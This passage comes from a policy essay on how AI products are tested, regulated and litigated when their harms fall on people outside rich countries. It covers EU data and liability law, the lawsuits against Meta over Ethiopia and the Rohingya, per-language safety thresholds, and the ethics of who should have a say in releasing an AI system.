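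Even with these doubts, the study is a strong counterexample to the idea that testing in Africa is a sign of exploitation. A Kenyan ethics committee reviewed it. The comparison group received Penda's usual care, as the unscreened women in India received theirs, but nobody withheld a proven treatment, because the researchers didn't yet know whether the assistant helped. An ethics committee in a rich country could reasonably have approved the same design. Penda wanted the tool for its own patients and could keep using it afterwards. It was also accountable to those patients, who pay for their visits and can go to another clinic.

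### Do European rules push data collection abroad?

Van Kolfschooten and colleagues fear that the history of drug trials will repeat itself with health data. Medical AI needs a great many patient records. In the EU, these sit in incompatible systems, their owners charge a lot for them, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids using health data unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The EU's AI Act and medical device rules add further requirements. A developer can avoid much of this by gathering records in countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, where the law is laxer or regulators rarely enforce it. It can then sell the finished product in Europe, because EU law regulates the product much more closely than how the developer obtained the data.

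The GDPR applies to processing in the context of a company's EU establishment, wherever the processing takes place, and its preamble extends the protection to people of any nationality or residence. It therefore covers a Dutch company that trains a model in Amsterdam on identifiable records of Kenyan patients. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues overstate the legal gap when they write that developers based in the EU can train models on data from elsewhere without having to follow the GDPR. The gap does exist for a company based outside the EU that collects records in Kenya, trains its model elsewhere and sells only the result in Europe.

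The AI Act does little to fill this gap. It requires developers of high-risk systems, which include much medical AI, to use relevant and representative data and to have procedures covering where the data came from. It doesn't require that Kenyan patients' consent met the standard European patients could expect, or that Kenyan patients receive anything in return. The rules on medical devices require clinical investigations to be conducted ethically, but many AI devices don't need a clinical investigation, and the rules don't cover data from a health app.

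So the law leaves room for ethics dumping, but the paper offers much less evidence that European law causes it. It describes Facebook's free internet service in African countries, Google's Wi-Fi hotspots in Lagos and the import of foreign AI products, but says these aren't direct results of EU regulation. It cites research showing that companies collect health data on a large scale in poorer countries, and one study suggesting that data protection rules affect where drug trials take place. It also says the full extent of the practice is hard to trace because developers keep their data agreements secret. It doesn't identify a company that moved its collection of health data abroad to escape EU law, whereas in the Seroquel case the company's own spokesman gave the reason.

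Developers could also have other reasons to collect data abroad. Records may be cheaper there, and a developer that wants its product to work for Africans needs African data. The AI Act's requirement for representative data could give a European developer a good reason to collect data in Nairobi. Comparing companies that sell mainly in Europe with similar ones that don't, before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018, could help separate these explanations. If the European sellers moved more of their collection abroad than the others did, the GDPR would be a likely cause.

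Van Kolfschooten and colleagues propose that the EU approve an AI product only if its data were collected ethically, wherever that took place, as it formally requires for drug trials. The Seroquel approval shows that such a condition can amount to no more than a signed statement. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues also acknowledge that their proposal would impose European standards on countries that had no part in writing them, and they suggest agreements to share benefits with the people who supply the data. However, a share in an algorithm is of little use to a clinic that lacks the equipment to run it.

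### The cost of not testing

If developers responded to these scandals by no longer testing in poorer countries, people there would still get AI products, but without evidence that the products work there. In *The Safety Illusion*, Nafuka calls this "algorithmic dumping". She expects models trained on British or American medical records to misread the shorthand of clinicians in southern Africa and to recommend intensive care where none is available. She wants health ministries to demand a safety certificate from the seller, so that a poorly funded buyer doesn't have to prove that a product is dangerous. She doesn't measure how often such errors happen, but van Kolfschooten and colleagues cite research in which a tool for detecting breast cancer worked less well in sub-Saharan Africa than in rich countries.

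A local trial exposes a limited number of people to a product's faults while someone is watching for them, whereas an untested release exposes everyone to faults that may go unnoticed. That is a reason to test a system where people will use it, but it doesn't excuse testing there for the benefit of people elsewhere. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, made this distinction by allowing research on a disadvantaged population only if it responded to that population's health needs and priorities. Penda's study easily meets that condition, but a placebo trial of a new formulation for the European market is much harder to justify under it.

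Careless trials can also make people refuse things that would help them. In 2003 three states in northern Nigeria, including Kano, halted polio vaccination over rumours that the vaccine caused infertility or contained HIV. Datti Ahmed, a doctor who helped lead the boycott, cited Pfizer's Trovan trial, in which he said "our people were used as guinea pigs". Jegede also blames the Iraq war, rivalry between Nigerian parties and older fears of population control, so nobody can say how much the trial contributed. The boycott in Kano lasted 11 months, and polio spread from northern Nigeria to countries that had been free of it.

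## Can the law make developers pay for harm to outsiders?

If a clinic buys an untested diagnostic program that misleads its doctors, the clinic and its patients might be able to sue the developer. In the cost-of-care model, each lawsuit that is likely to succeed raises λ, the share of the harm that the developer bears. For people far from the developer, success depends on whether a court will hear their case and whether the law recognises their kind of harm. Lawmakers can also set a minimum standard for releasing a system, which applies before anyone is hurt.

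### Negligence and strict liability

Under *negligence*, an injurer pays for the harm it causes only if it took less care than the law requires, while under *strict liability* it pays however careful it was.

The two rules have different effects when some victims never sue. In the earlier invented example, expected harm starts at $10 million, each unit of care costs $1 million and halves the remaining harm, and three units is best for society. Suppose victims recover half their losses on average (λ = 0.5) and courts treat anything below three units as negligent. The table gives the developer's expected total cost.

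| Units of care | Strict liability ($m) | Negligence ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 3.63 | 3 |

The developer stops at two units of care under strict liability but adds the third under negligence, because meeting the required standard frees it from paying any damages. In this example, negligence leads to enough care whenever λ is above 0.4, while strict liability does so only when λ is above 0.8.

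But negligence is harder to prove, which lowers λ. A family in Bahir Dar would have to show how many Amharic-speaking reviewers a company in California employed and how many it should have employed. If judges measure reasonable care by industry practice, and no developer tests in Amharic, the family could lose even with perfect evidence of what the company did.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

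The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes companies strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, so nobody has yet been able to use it.

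Anyone injured by a defective product can claim, including people who never bought or used it, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative instead. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect that is likely but too technically complex for the victim to prove. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

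A company escapes liability if the scientific knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer that never tested its product in Maltese couldn't rely on this defence if an ordinary test would have revealed the fault. Under the directive, a company can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control.

It covers only some kinds of harm, however:

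| Harm | Example | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | Yes |
| Psychological harm | A victim develops a disorder after an accident | Yes, if medically recognised |
| Loss of data | A faulty program deletes family photographs | Yes, unless the data were for professional use |
| Discrimination | A recruitment program rejects qualified women | No |
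| Wrongful suspicion | A false face match leads to an arrest | Not by itself |

Robert Williams would therefore have had no claim under the directive for his 30 hours in custody unless they had caused a medically recognised disorder. It is less clear whether the directive covers bad advice from a chatbot. Its preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product, so a company could argue that a dangerous answer is information and not a fault in its software.

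The directive doesn't require the injured person to be an EU citizen or resident, but this helps foreigners mainly while they are in Europe. A Kenyan tourist hit by a self-driving car in Berlin could use it. A Nigerian injured at home by a French company's product could sue the company in France, but if the product was on sale in Nigeria, EU rules would normally require the French court to apply Nigerian law instead of the directive.

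A second proposal would have made it easier to claim for some of the harms that the directive leaves out. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive still required claimants to prove fault, but it let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the harm. According to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025), the proposal would have simplified claims by job applicants whom an AI system had discriminated against.

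The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, after judging that governments were unlikely to agree on it (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive on adapting non-contractual civil*). A European Parliament committee had also called it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). People can still sue over discrimination or wrongful suspicion under existing national laws, but they don't get the extra help with evidence that the proposal would have provided.

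### The Ethiopian claim in Kenya

Abrham Meareg's petition against Meta relies on Kenya's constitution rather than the law on defective products. The petitioners argue, among other things, that Meta discriminates by race and ethnic and social origin because it treats Facebook users in some countries better than those in Africa. They are therefore asking a court to decide whether unequal care is itself illegal. They want Meta to stop promoting hateful posts, employ enough moderators who know the right languages, and set up a victims' fund of more than a billion dollars.

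In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), in the High Court of Kenya, Meta objected that the events took place in Ethiopia, that Abrham and his fellow petitioner Fisseha Tekle are Ethiopian, and that Kenya's constitution has no force abroad. Justice L. N. Mugambi held that the court could examine decisions that moderators made in Kenya even if those decisions affected people's rights in other countries. He also found that the petition raised questions important enough for a bench of at least three judges, including whether there is "intentional algorithmic bias" between regions.

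This was a limited victory. Kenyan courts throw out a claim at this stage only if it is plainly hopeless, and the judge did not decide whether Meta had discriminated. Amnesty International USA reports that Meta's lawyers then asked for permission to appeal. According to Gathimba, a hearing on whether the petitioners may add new evidence was set for 12 November 2026.

A related case may make it harder for companies to avoid Kenyan courts by moving their moderators abroad. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and its contractor Sama over working conditions in 2022. Nothias (2026) writes in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that Motaung's lawyers helped persuade a judge to keep Meta in the case by pointing out that it offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue in Kenya. If courts accept this reasoning more widely, Meta could avoid their jurisdiction only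 by giving up that revenue.

That case and one by 183 other moderators have also moved slowly. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stop the cases in September 2024. The next rulings were due on 12 February 2026, but the judge postponed them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Nothias thinks Meta has used procedural objections largely to stall. Any defendant may contest a court's authority, but each year of delay hurts a family that has fled its country far more than it hurts a large company.

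Even a final victory might be hard to enforce, since Meta says it has no staff or infrastructure in Kenya. The petitioners could ask a California court to enforce an award of money. Forcing Meta to hire moderators or redesign its algorithm would be much harder, because California's statute on foreign judgments covers only awards of money.

### The Rohingya claim in California

Rohingya refugees sued Meta in its home state, where the courts clearly had jurisdiction over the company. Their class action sought at least $150 billion for negligence and a defective product. They alleged that Facebook's design rewarded hateful posts with attention, that its algorithm then spread those posts, and that users could write in Burmese but report posts only through an English menu.

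A federal judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* notes that they sued about three years after Meta published the report it had commissioned on Myanmar. The EU's new directive gives victims three years from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

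In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), three appeal judges upheld the dismissal on 28 April for a different reason. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, prevents courts from treating an online company as the publisher of what other people post. The plaintiffs argued that they were suing over Facebook's design, not over the posts. The judges replied that their court's earlier decisions counted recommending posts as part of publishing them. Section 230 may not protect the maker of a chatbot, because a chatbot writes its own answers.

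The missing Burmese reporting menu was the plaintiffs' clearest example of unequal care. They alleged that the algorithm promoted toxic posts everywhere, but the menu was a safeguard that English speakers had and Burmese speakers lacked. In another 2025 case, the same court had held that Section 230 doesn't necessarily block claims about a platform's reporting tools. But the Rohingya plaintiffs' lawyers mentioned the menu only once in their opening brief and didn't defend the argument in their reply, so the judges treated it as abandoned.

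The plaintiffs also asked the court to apply Myanmar's law, which has no equivalent of Section 230. Their expert found no Myanmar case about a social media company. The judges accepted that Myanmar had a real interest in protecting its people, but found this interest "insufficiently incorporated into the positive law of the country". So weak law in the victims' own country can weaken their claim in a foreign court. The Rohingya could hardly have strengthened Myanmar's law, since its government was persecuting them.

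All three judges wrote that their court had read Section 230 too broadly. Two of them urged a larger panel to reconsider and cited a 2024 decision by another federal appeals court. That decision let a mother sue TikTok after its algorithm recommended a dangerous challenge to her daughter, who died attempting it. The Rohingya plaintiffs asked for a rehearing, which Meta opposed in June (Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

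A rehearing might not save their case, because they would still have to overcome the two-year deadline. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, argues that the panel could have upheld the ruling on the deadline alone, and that the judges raised Section 230 on their own initiative to criticise it.

American states got further with their lawsuit against Meta over harm to children. The trial judge allowed some of their claims to proceed. In August, the same appeal court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal and refused to delay the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt* (2026). But EPIC, an American privacy group, explains that the court ruled only that Meta had appealed too early. The ruling therefore didn't narrow Meta's protection under Section 230.

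Leverage alone doesn't explain the states' success. They accused Meta of designing its products to make children use them compulsively, a claim that depended less on the content of particular posts than the Rohingya's claim did. But the states also had government lawyers and public budgets, while the Rohingya had no state attorney general to sue on their behalf.

### Who pays for the lawsuit, and what is a life worth?

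Few people in Bahir Dar or a refugee camp can pay lawyers to fight Meta for years. Foxglove, a British non-profit, supports the petitioners in Kenya, and Edelson, an American law firm, represents the Rohingya. Such support makes these cases possible, but it also lets the supporters decide which cases go ahead. A non-profit may prefer a claim that could set a precedent, and a firm that works for a share of the award needs the award to be large. The EU directive lets a representative bring a claim for many injured people at once, which spreads the cost of a lawsuit but doesn't provide the money to start it.

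The way courts calculate damages can also leave poor victims with less protection. Suppose two people die at 40 and would each have worked another 25 years. If one earned $60,000 a year and the other $1,500, their families lose $1.5 million and $37,500 in income. A developer that has to pay only for lost income has 40 times as much financial reason to prevent the first death. The EU directive also covers non-material losses such as grief, but only as far as national law compensates them.

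Making developers pay the same sum for every death would remove this difference, but it might drive them out of poor countries. Suppose a product earns $1 million a year in a poor country and causes one death there each year. If the developer pays $37,500 per death, it will stay and have little reason to improve the product. If it pays $1.5 million, it will leave unless it can prevent the death for less than $1 million. Leaving might be a good result if the product is a video game, but a terrible one if it is a medical assistant that prevents several deaths for every one it causes.

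Companies sometimes withdraw a service to avoid a legal cost. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since 2023 because a new law would have required it to pay publishers, and Canada is a far richer market than Ethiopia. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making companies pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. This would bring back negligence and its problems of proof, although courts could ease those by requiring the developer to show that it had been careful.

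### A release rule based on the worst-served group

A regulator could also forbid the release of a system until it is safe enough for each group. In this invented example, a chatbot has a filter for dangerous answers, and the regulator allows it to miss no more than 5% of them:

| Language | Share of dangerous answers | Share the filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2% |
| B | 20% | 3% |
| C | 8% | 4% |
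| D | 2% | 30% |
| All languages | 100% | 2.9% |

The filter's average miss rate is low enough to pass easily, even though it misses almost a third of dangerous answers in language D. A rule based on the average also gives developers the wrong incentive, because lowering the miss rate in language A from 2% to 1% would improve the average by 0.7 percentage points, more than the 0.6 points gained by removing every miss in language D.

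If the limit applies to each language separately, the filter fails to meet it, and the developer can't earn anything from speakers of language A until it fixes the filter for language D. Speakers of D then benefit from the larger group's value to the company, even if they have no leverage of their own. NIST's advice to set a face recognition threshold for the group with the most false positives follows the same idea, but buyers can ignore it.

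The limit should apply to each group's error rate, not to the ratio between groups, because a developer could meet a limit on the ratio by making the filter worse in language A.

Developers could also respond by dropping language D, which would leave its speakers without the product. But dropping official support for a language doesn't stop people from using a chatbot in that language. Llama-3.3 answers questions in Vietnamese, which Meta doesn't officially support. A regulator could therefore apply the limit to any language in which people are likely to use the product. Developers of face recognition cameras are less able to exclude a group, because a shop can't keep its camera from scanning the women who walk past.

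The regulator needs at least 59 examples from a group to be 95% confident that a filter's true error rate for that group is below 5%, even if the filter makes no mistakes in the test. That is manageable for one language, but the number of tests grows quickly if the regulator also wants results by age, sex and dialect. Someone has to decide which groups to check, and the rule doesn't protect a group that nobody thought of. If a language is so hard that no developer can meet the limit in it, the regulator has to choose between keeping a useful product from everyone and waiving the limit for the people it most wanted to protect.

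### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. They must also look for biases that could endanger people's health, safety or basic rights, and take steps to correct them. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate for any group. The data and bias requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for most high-risk uses.

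Representative data can still leave a small group badly served. If 2% of the people a system is meant for speak language D, a representative set of 100,000 examples contains only 2,000 in that language. A developer might need ten times as many to reach the same accuracy as in language A. The duty to correct biases could require the developer to collect the extra examples, but the Act sets no limit on the remaining difference in accuracy.

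The data duties also would not have applied to most of the moderation and chatbot failures. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, border control and some police work, but not content moderation, and an ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk either.

The Act protects people based on where a system is used, not on their nationality. A lie detector for EU borders would need data that represent the foreign travellers it is used on, even though they can't vote in the EU. But a European company that sells a medical system only in Kenya doesn't have to follow the Act there. If it sells the same system in Germany, its data must represent German patients but needn't represent Kenyan ones.

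People harmed by a system can complain to a regulator, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. A breach of the Act could still help them sue under the product liability directive, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. A German patient could use this presumption against the developer, but a patient in Nairobi injured by the same fault would usually have to rely on Kenyan law.

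## Should people exposed to a risk help decide about it?

The same faulty product could injure patients in Germany and in Nairobi, but only the German patients can vote for members of the European Parliament, which helped write the AI Act. Some philosophers argue that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, wherever they live. Others care more about whether people exposed to a risk are treated fairly than about who votes.

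### A vote for everyone affected

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should take part in making it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defends the principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) by asking how a democracy should choose its voters. It can't choose them by a vote, because someone would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. Most states give the vote to people who share a territory and a history. Goodin thinks this makes sense only because such people usually affect one another's lives. But a state's decisions can also affect outsiders. For example, a fishing quota that binds only one country's fishermen also affects foreign ones.

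Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* adds that living nearby has only ever mattered as a rough sign of how often, how deeply, how certainly and in how many ways people affect each other. A woman in Kano who asks a chatbot about her children's health every week may depend more on decisions made in California than on those made by most of her neighbours.

But Goodin is writing about elections. His principle is about who should vote on a question that ought to go to a vote, and we need other principles to decide which questions those are. He also accepts that private life and the internal running of businesses need some protection from interference by everyone they might affect. So to apply his principle to an AI release, we also have to argue that the release isn't just the company's own business. The risk to strangers' health is a plausible argument, since governments already regulate medicines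 for that reason.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks when other considerations can override it. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total harm, whoever gets the benefits. A factory could pass this test even if its neighbours bore all the health risk from its pollution and received little of the money.

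Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict. Nobody could drive in Stockholm, because a stranger's journey doesn't benefit the pedestrians it endangers. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. You and I endanger each other by driving, but we are both better off if we can both drive. Similarly, I may live near a factory that makes things for you while you live near one that makes things for me.

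Such a system could still leave one class with all the dangerous jobs and barely any of the gains. Hansson's final rule requires a risk to be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. He calls this proposal preliminary, and it leaves open how to judge equity.

One of Hansson's examples shows how this view can lead to more deaths. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and the only available repairman would have a 90% chance of dying if he went in to fix the leak. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Minimising expected deaths means sending him in, since the expected number of deaths is then 0.9 instead of 10. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. Many people would hesitate to order him in, but releasing the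 gas would probably kill about ten neighbours.

Hansson's rule gives people a claim to fair treatment, which is different from a vote on the risk. A developer could treat people fairly without consulting them, and a majority could vote to treat a minority unfairly.

### A health chatbot in Hausa

Machine translation has turned antibiotics into insecticides, according to a United Nations scientific panel cited by Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. Suppose a developer could release a health chatbot that makes such mistakes in Hausa. These invented figures compare a year with the chatbot to a year without it, for a million users:

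| Users | Serious illnesses prevented | Serious illnesses caused | Net illnesses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 who live far from a clinic | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| 400,000 who live near a clinic | 20 | 100 | −80 |
| All users | 320 | 160 | 160 |

Between these two options, cost-benefit analysis favours release. Hansson's rule favours it only if the people near a clinic get something in return or the developer changes the product, for example by having it send them to the clinic. Users can choose not to use the chatbot, but that does little to make the risk their own decision if nobody has told them how often it is wrong. And when a mother asks about her child's fever, the child bears the risk without having chosen it.

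If all the users voted in their own interest, the 600,000 would outvote the 400,000, so a majority vote can expose the same minority to the risk that cost-benefit analysis would. Goodin's *Democratically Binding* (2011) doesn't equate democracy with majority rule, and suggests requiring larger majorities for some decisions to protect entrenched minorities.

Letting more people vote could make things worse. Suppose the developer also has nine million English-speaking customers, and fixing the Hausa version would add a few cents to their bills. Each has a small stake, but together they could outvote the Hausa speakers nine to one. Goodin argues that including unaffected people does no harm because their random votes will cancel out, but people with a small stake won't vote at random.

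One remedy, described in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, is to give people influence in proportion to their stakes. If each Hausa speaker had 100 times as much at stake as an English-speaking customer, the Hausa speakers would outvote the customers by 100 to 9. But votes weighted exactly by stakes would give the same result as a cost-benefit analysis. In the table, the people far from a clinic would outvote the others by 240 to 80, and the others would still bear the risk.

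A vote on whether to release the chatbot also leaves out the option of repairing it. Suppose Hausa-speaking nurses could cut the harm from 160 illnesses a year to 40, but would need a year to do it. Over five years, releasing the chatbot without repairing it would prevent a net 800 illnesses. Waiting for the repair would prevent 1,120, and releasing the chatbot now while the nurses worked on it would prevent 1,280. The last option is best only if the developer finishes the repair, which it may have little reason to do after the release.

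Hausa speakers might therefore gain more from helping to set the conditions of release than from voting on whether to release the chatbot. A panel of patients, parents and nurses could help decide how many errors are acceptable, when the chatbot should send people to a clinic and how soon the developer must fix a reported fault. The panel could be allowed to suspend the service if the developer broke these conditions, and a regulator could overrule the panel. That would give people near a clinic some protection without letting any one of them take the chatbot away from everybody else.

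### Who counts, and who can speak for them?

Such a panel is possible only if someone can work out whom the product will affect. The all-affected principle, which gives a vote to everyone a decision affects, is circular because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Goodin avoids this by including everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Since the choice of what to vote on also affects people, his solution would give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

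Goodin knows this is impossible in practice, and suggests as a fallback that international law could compensate people for the effects of other countries' decisions. The Rohingya's case against Meta shows how far existing law is from that. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* objects that Goodin's version, although the only coherent one, can't draw the boundaries of an electorate, which is what the principle was meant to do.

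*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* raises a different problem, that arguments for global democracy based on the principle don't specify what is wrong with being affected. A rival company that loses customers to the Hausa chatbot is affected, for example, but that hardly entitles it to a say in the release. Hansson's focus on exposure to harm avoids much of this difficulty. A developer can also identify the group at risk without a list of names. Anyone who launches a health chatbot in Hausa knows that Hausa speakers and their children will suffer from its mistakes. Predicting who might be harmed by a general-purpose model is much harder, because people use it for everything from homework to hiring.

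Giving each exposed person a veto would stop almost everything. If each of 1,000 people independently had a 99% chance of agreeing to a release, the chance of them all agreeing would be about 1 in 23,000. Hansson warns that vetoes would create "a society of stalemates", in which I could stop you heating your house with coal and you could stop me driving. He doesn't think asking what people *would* agree to solves the problem either, because people differ in how much risk they will accept. A collective power to suspend a product, like the panel's, avoids the stalemate but requires representatives.

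Goodin's discussion of guardians, who act for people unable to vote, suggests two tests for representatives. They need to know what is good for the people they represent and be willing to act on it even when their own interests differ. A parent usually passes both for a young child, but a government may fail the second. Gathimba thinks Kenya's government did when it put outsourcing jobs ahead of the claims against Meta.

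Members of expert bodies can have divided interests too. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies, has set up an Africa AI Council whose eight independent members include executives from Google, Microsoft and the French telecoms company Orange, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council*. Another member directs a language hub at Masakhane, a grassroots community of researchers who work on African languages. The executives know the industry, but their employers sell products the council may need to criticise.

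Ordinary users may have the right interests but know too little about AI. Professor Ayiro, a Kenyan academic quoted in The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*, wants public consultation on Kenya's AI policy to involve "the right audience", because a hall full of people who know nothing about AI would give "obvious answers". His concern is a better reason to inform participants first than to leave them out, since people can notice some errors without technical knowledge. A nurse in Kano, for example, can notice that a language model has recommended an insecticide without knowing how the model works.

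### What power do African institutions have?

Information or advice from the people affected can help if a developer doesn't know about a fault. If the developer knows but has too little to lose by ignoring it, only the power to impose losses on it, such as by blocking or delaying a product, is likely to help.

Kenya can provide information through its role in international testing. It was the only African country to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when the network launched in 2024, and its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it (Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*). The network has ten members and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026).

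Kenya presumably handled the Swahili prompts and judged the answers in the network's joint chatbot test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) cautions against treating the results as a sign that any system is safe or suitable for release. The members also agree on good testing practices, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* sets out. Kenya can therefore influence how others measure safety in Swahili, but it has no vote through the network on whether a developer releases a model in Kenya.

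Kenya also needs more technical capacity to evaluate advanced foreign systems, according to Orembo, who serves on the committee developing the country's AI policy. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) reported in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office, and that only 26.8% of the countries they measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. They proposed an African AI Safety Institute and test suites for more than 25 African languages.

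Orembo thinks one regional institute working through the African Union is more realistic than 54 national ones, because it could pool scarce experts. She wants it to include civil society groups, since they often hear about harm before it is reported officially. She mainly argues that a model can pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and still do harm in a place where nobody has tested its translations and people can't challenge its decisions.

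However, existing safety institutes see unreleased models only because companies choose to let them. An African institute would probably have even less bargaining power, unless governments made testing a condition for selling to their hospitals and ministries. If many countries did this together, a developer that refused testing would lose a large market, which would give the institute some of the leverage that individual patients lack.

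A smaller project began on 27 October, when Eswatini's standards authority and an organisation called AICE Africa launched a centre to build African capacity to assess and certify AI systems, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). Its laboratory, which would test systems under local conditions, is still only proposed. Certification would matter to a developer only if buyers or the law demanded it.

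Other bodies offer advice. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) recommends that the Africa AI Council set up a temporary working group on AI safety. The new Africa Public Interest AI Council, which is separate, will also advise governments (Njaaga, *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*). Both would influence developers only indirectly, because a government would have to take the advice and then have some way to make a foreign company comply.

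### When has participation changed anything?

People who create a dataset in their own language can decide what it contains, and sometimes who may use it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018 by asking Māori speakers to read sentences aloud. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition, turned down companies that wanted the data, and lets others use it only to benefit Māori people. This gives Te Hiku a veto, but only over its own recordings. OpenAI didn't need Te Hiku's permission when it trained Whisper, its speech recognition system, on more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio from the internet.

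Developers have also asked the public how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The following year it added one principle from the exercise, about being accessible to people with disabilities, to the list it used to train Claude 3. Participation changed a product, but only Americans took part and the company chose which principle to adopt. Meta held discussions on similar questions with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US, but they too could only advise.

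Tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a Brooklyn complex with more than 700 flats, had more power when their landlord planned in 2018 to install face recognition at the entrances. Most of them were black, and they objected both to the surveillance and to the technology's higher error rates for black people. The flats were rent-regulated, so the landlord needed permission from a state housing agency. The tenants had no veto themselves, but they could file a formal objection with the agency, and more than 130 did. The landlord dropped the plan in November 2019, before the agency had ruled. Bad publicity may also have influenced the decision.

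In Amsterdam, the people at risk could only give advice. The city wanted to use an algorithm to choose which applicants for welfare benefits to investigate. An advisory council that included people on benefits opposed the plan, but the city went ahead with a trial in 2023. It then abandoned the algorithm because it had performed poorly in the trial and wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The council had been right to object, but its objection had not stopped the project. Its criticism may still have made officials look harder for unfair errors.

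Consultation of this kind can let an organisation claim to have listened while doing what it had planned anyway. Sherry Arnstein, an American planning expert, made this criticism in 1969 when she ranked forms of public participation by how much power they gave people. She classed informing and consulting people as tokenism, because nothing ensured that anyone would act on their views.

The African Observatory on Responsible AI suggests a partial remedy in a submission to the United Nations. It asks for African participation that goes beyond "symbolic inclusion", for travel money, and for public reports on whose input shaped the final decisions. If Anthropic or Amsterdam had to publish each recommendation they received and their response to it, outsiders could at least see how often advice affected their decisions. But Meta already publishes its replies to the Oversight Board, and some of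 the board's recommendations have still remained "in progress" for years.

### Can communities build their own safeguards?

People can use open-weight models to get around the developer's decisions. Hausa speakers can test such a model without asking for access, train it further on Hausa examples of safe answers, and fully control their own version. An essay published by Brookings, an American research institute, lists outside testing and extra safety training among the advantages of sharing models, but argues that African researchers would still depend on the developers. A company decides what to share and can keep its next model closed.

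Running and training models also takes specialised chips. The essay cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for machine learning competitions, in which only 1% had such chips on site and 4% paid for them through a cloud service. The other 95% relied on free online services with tight limits or on ordinary laptops. The essay recommends that African researchers pool computing power and specialise in testing models in African languages, so that they have something to offer developers in exchange for access. However, a developer that doesn't care about errors in Hausa may not want the tests.

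Open models can also shift safety work from the company to the people it neglected. If volunteers in Kano repair a model's answers about medicines, the developer saves the money it would have spent, and people who download the original version still get the bad advice. Anyone can use the same access to remove safeguards. A repaired copy protects only the people who use it or whom its users affect. If a man's face resembles a suspect's, improving his own copy of a face recognition program doesn't help him if the police keep using theirs.
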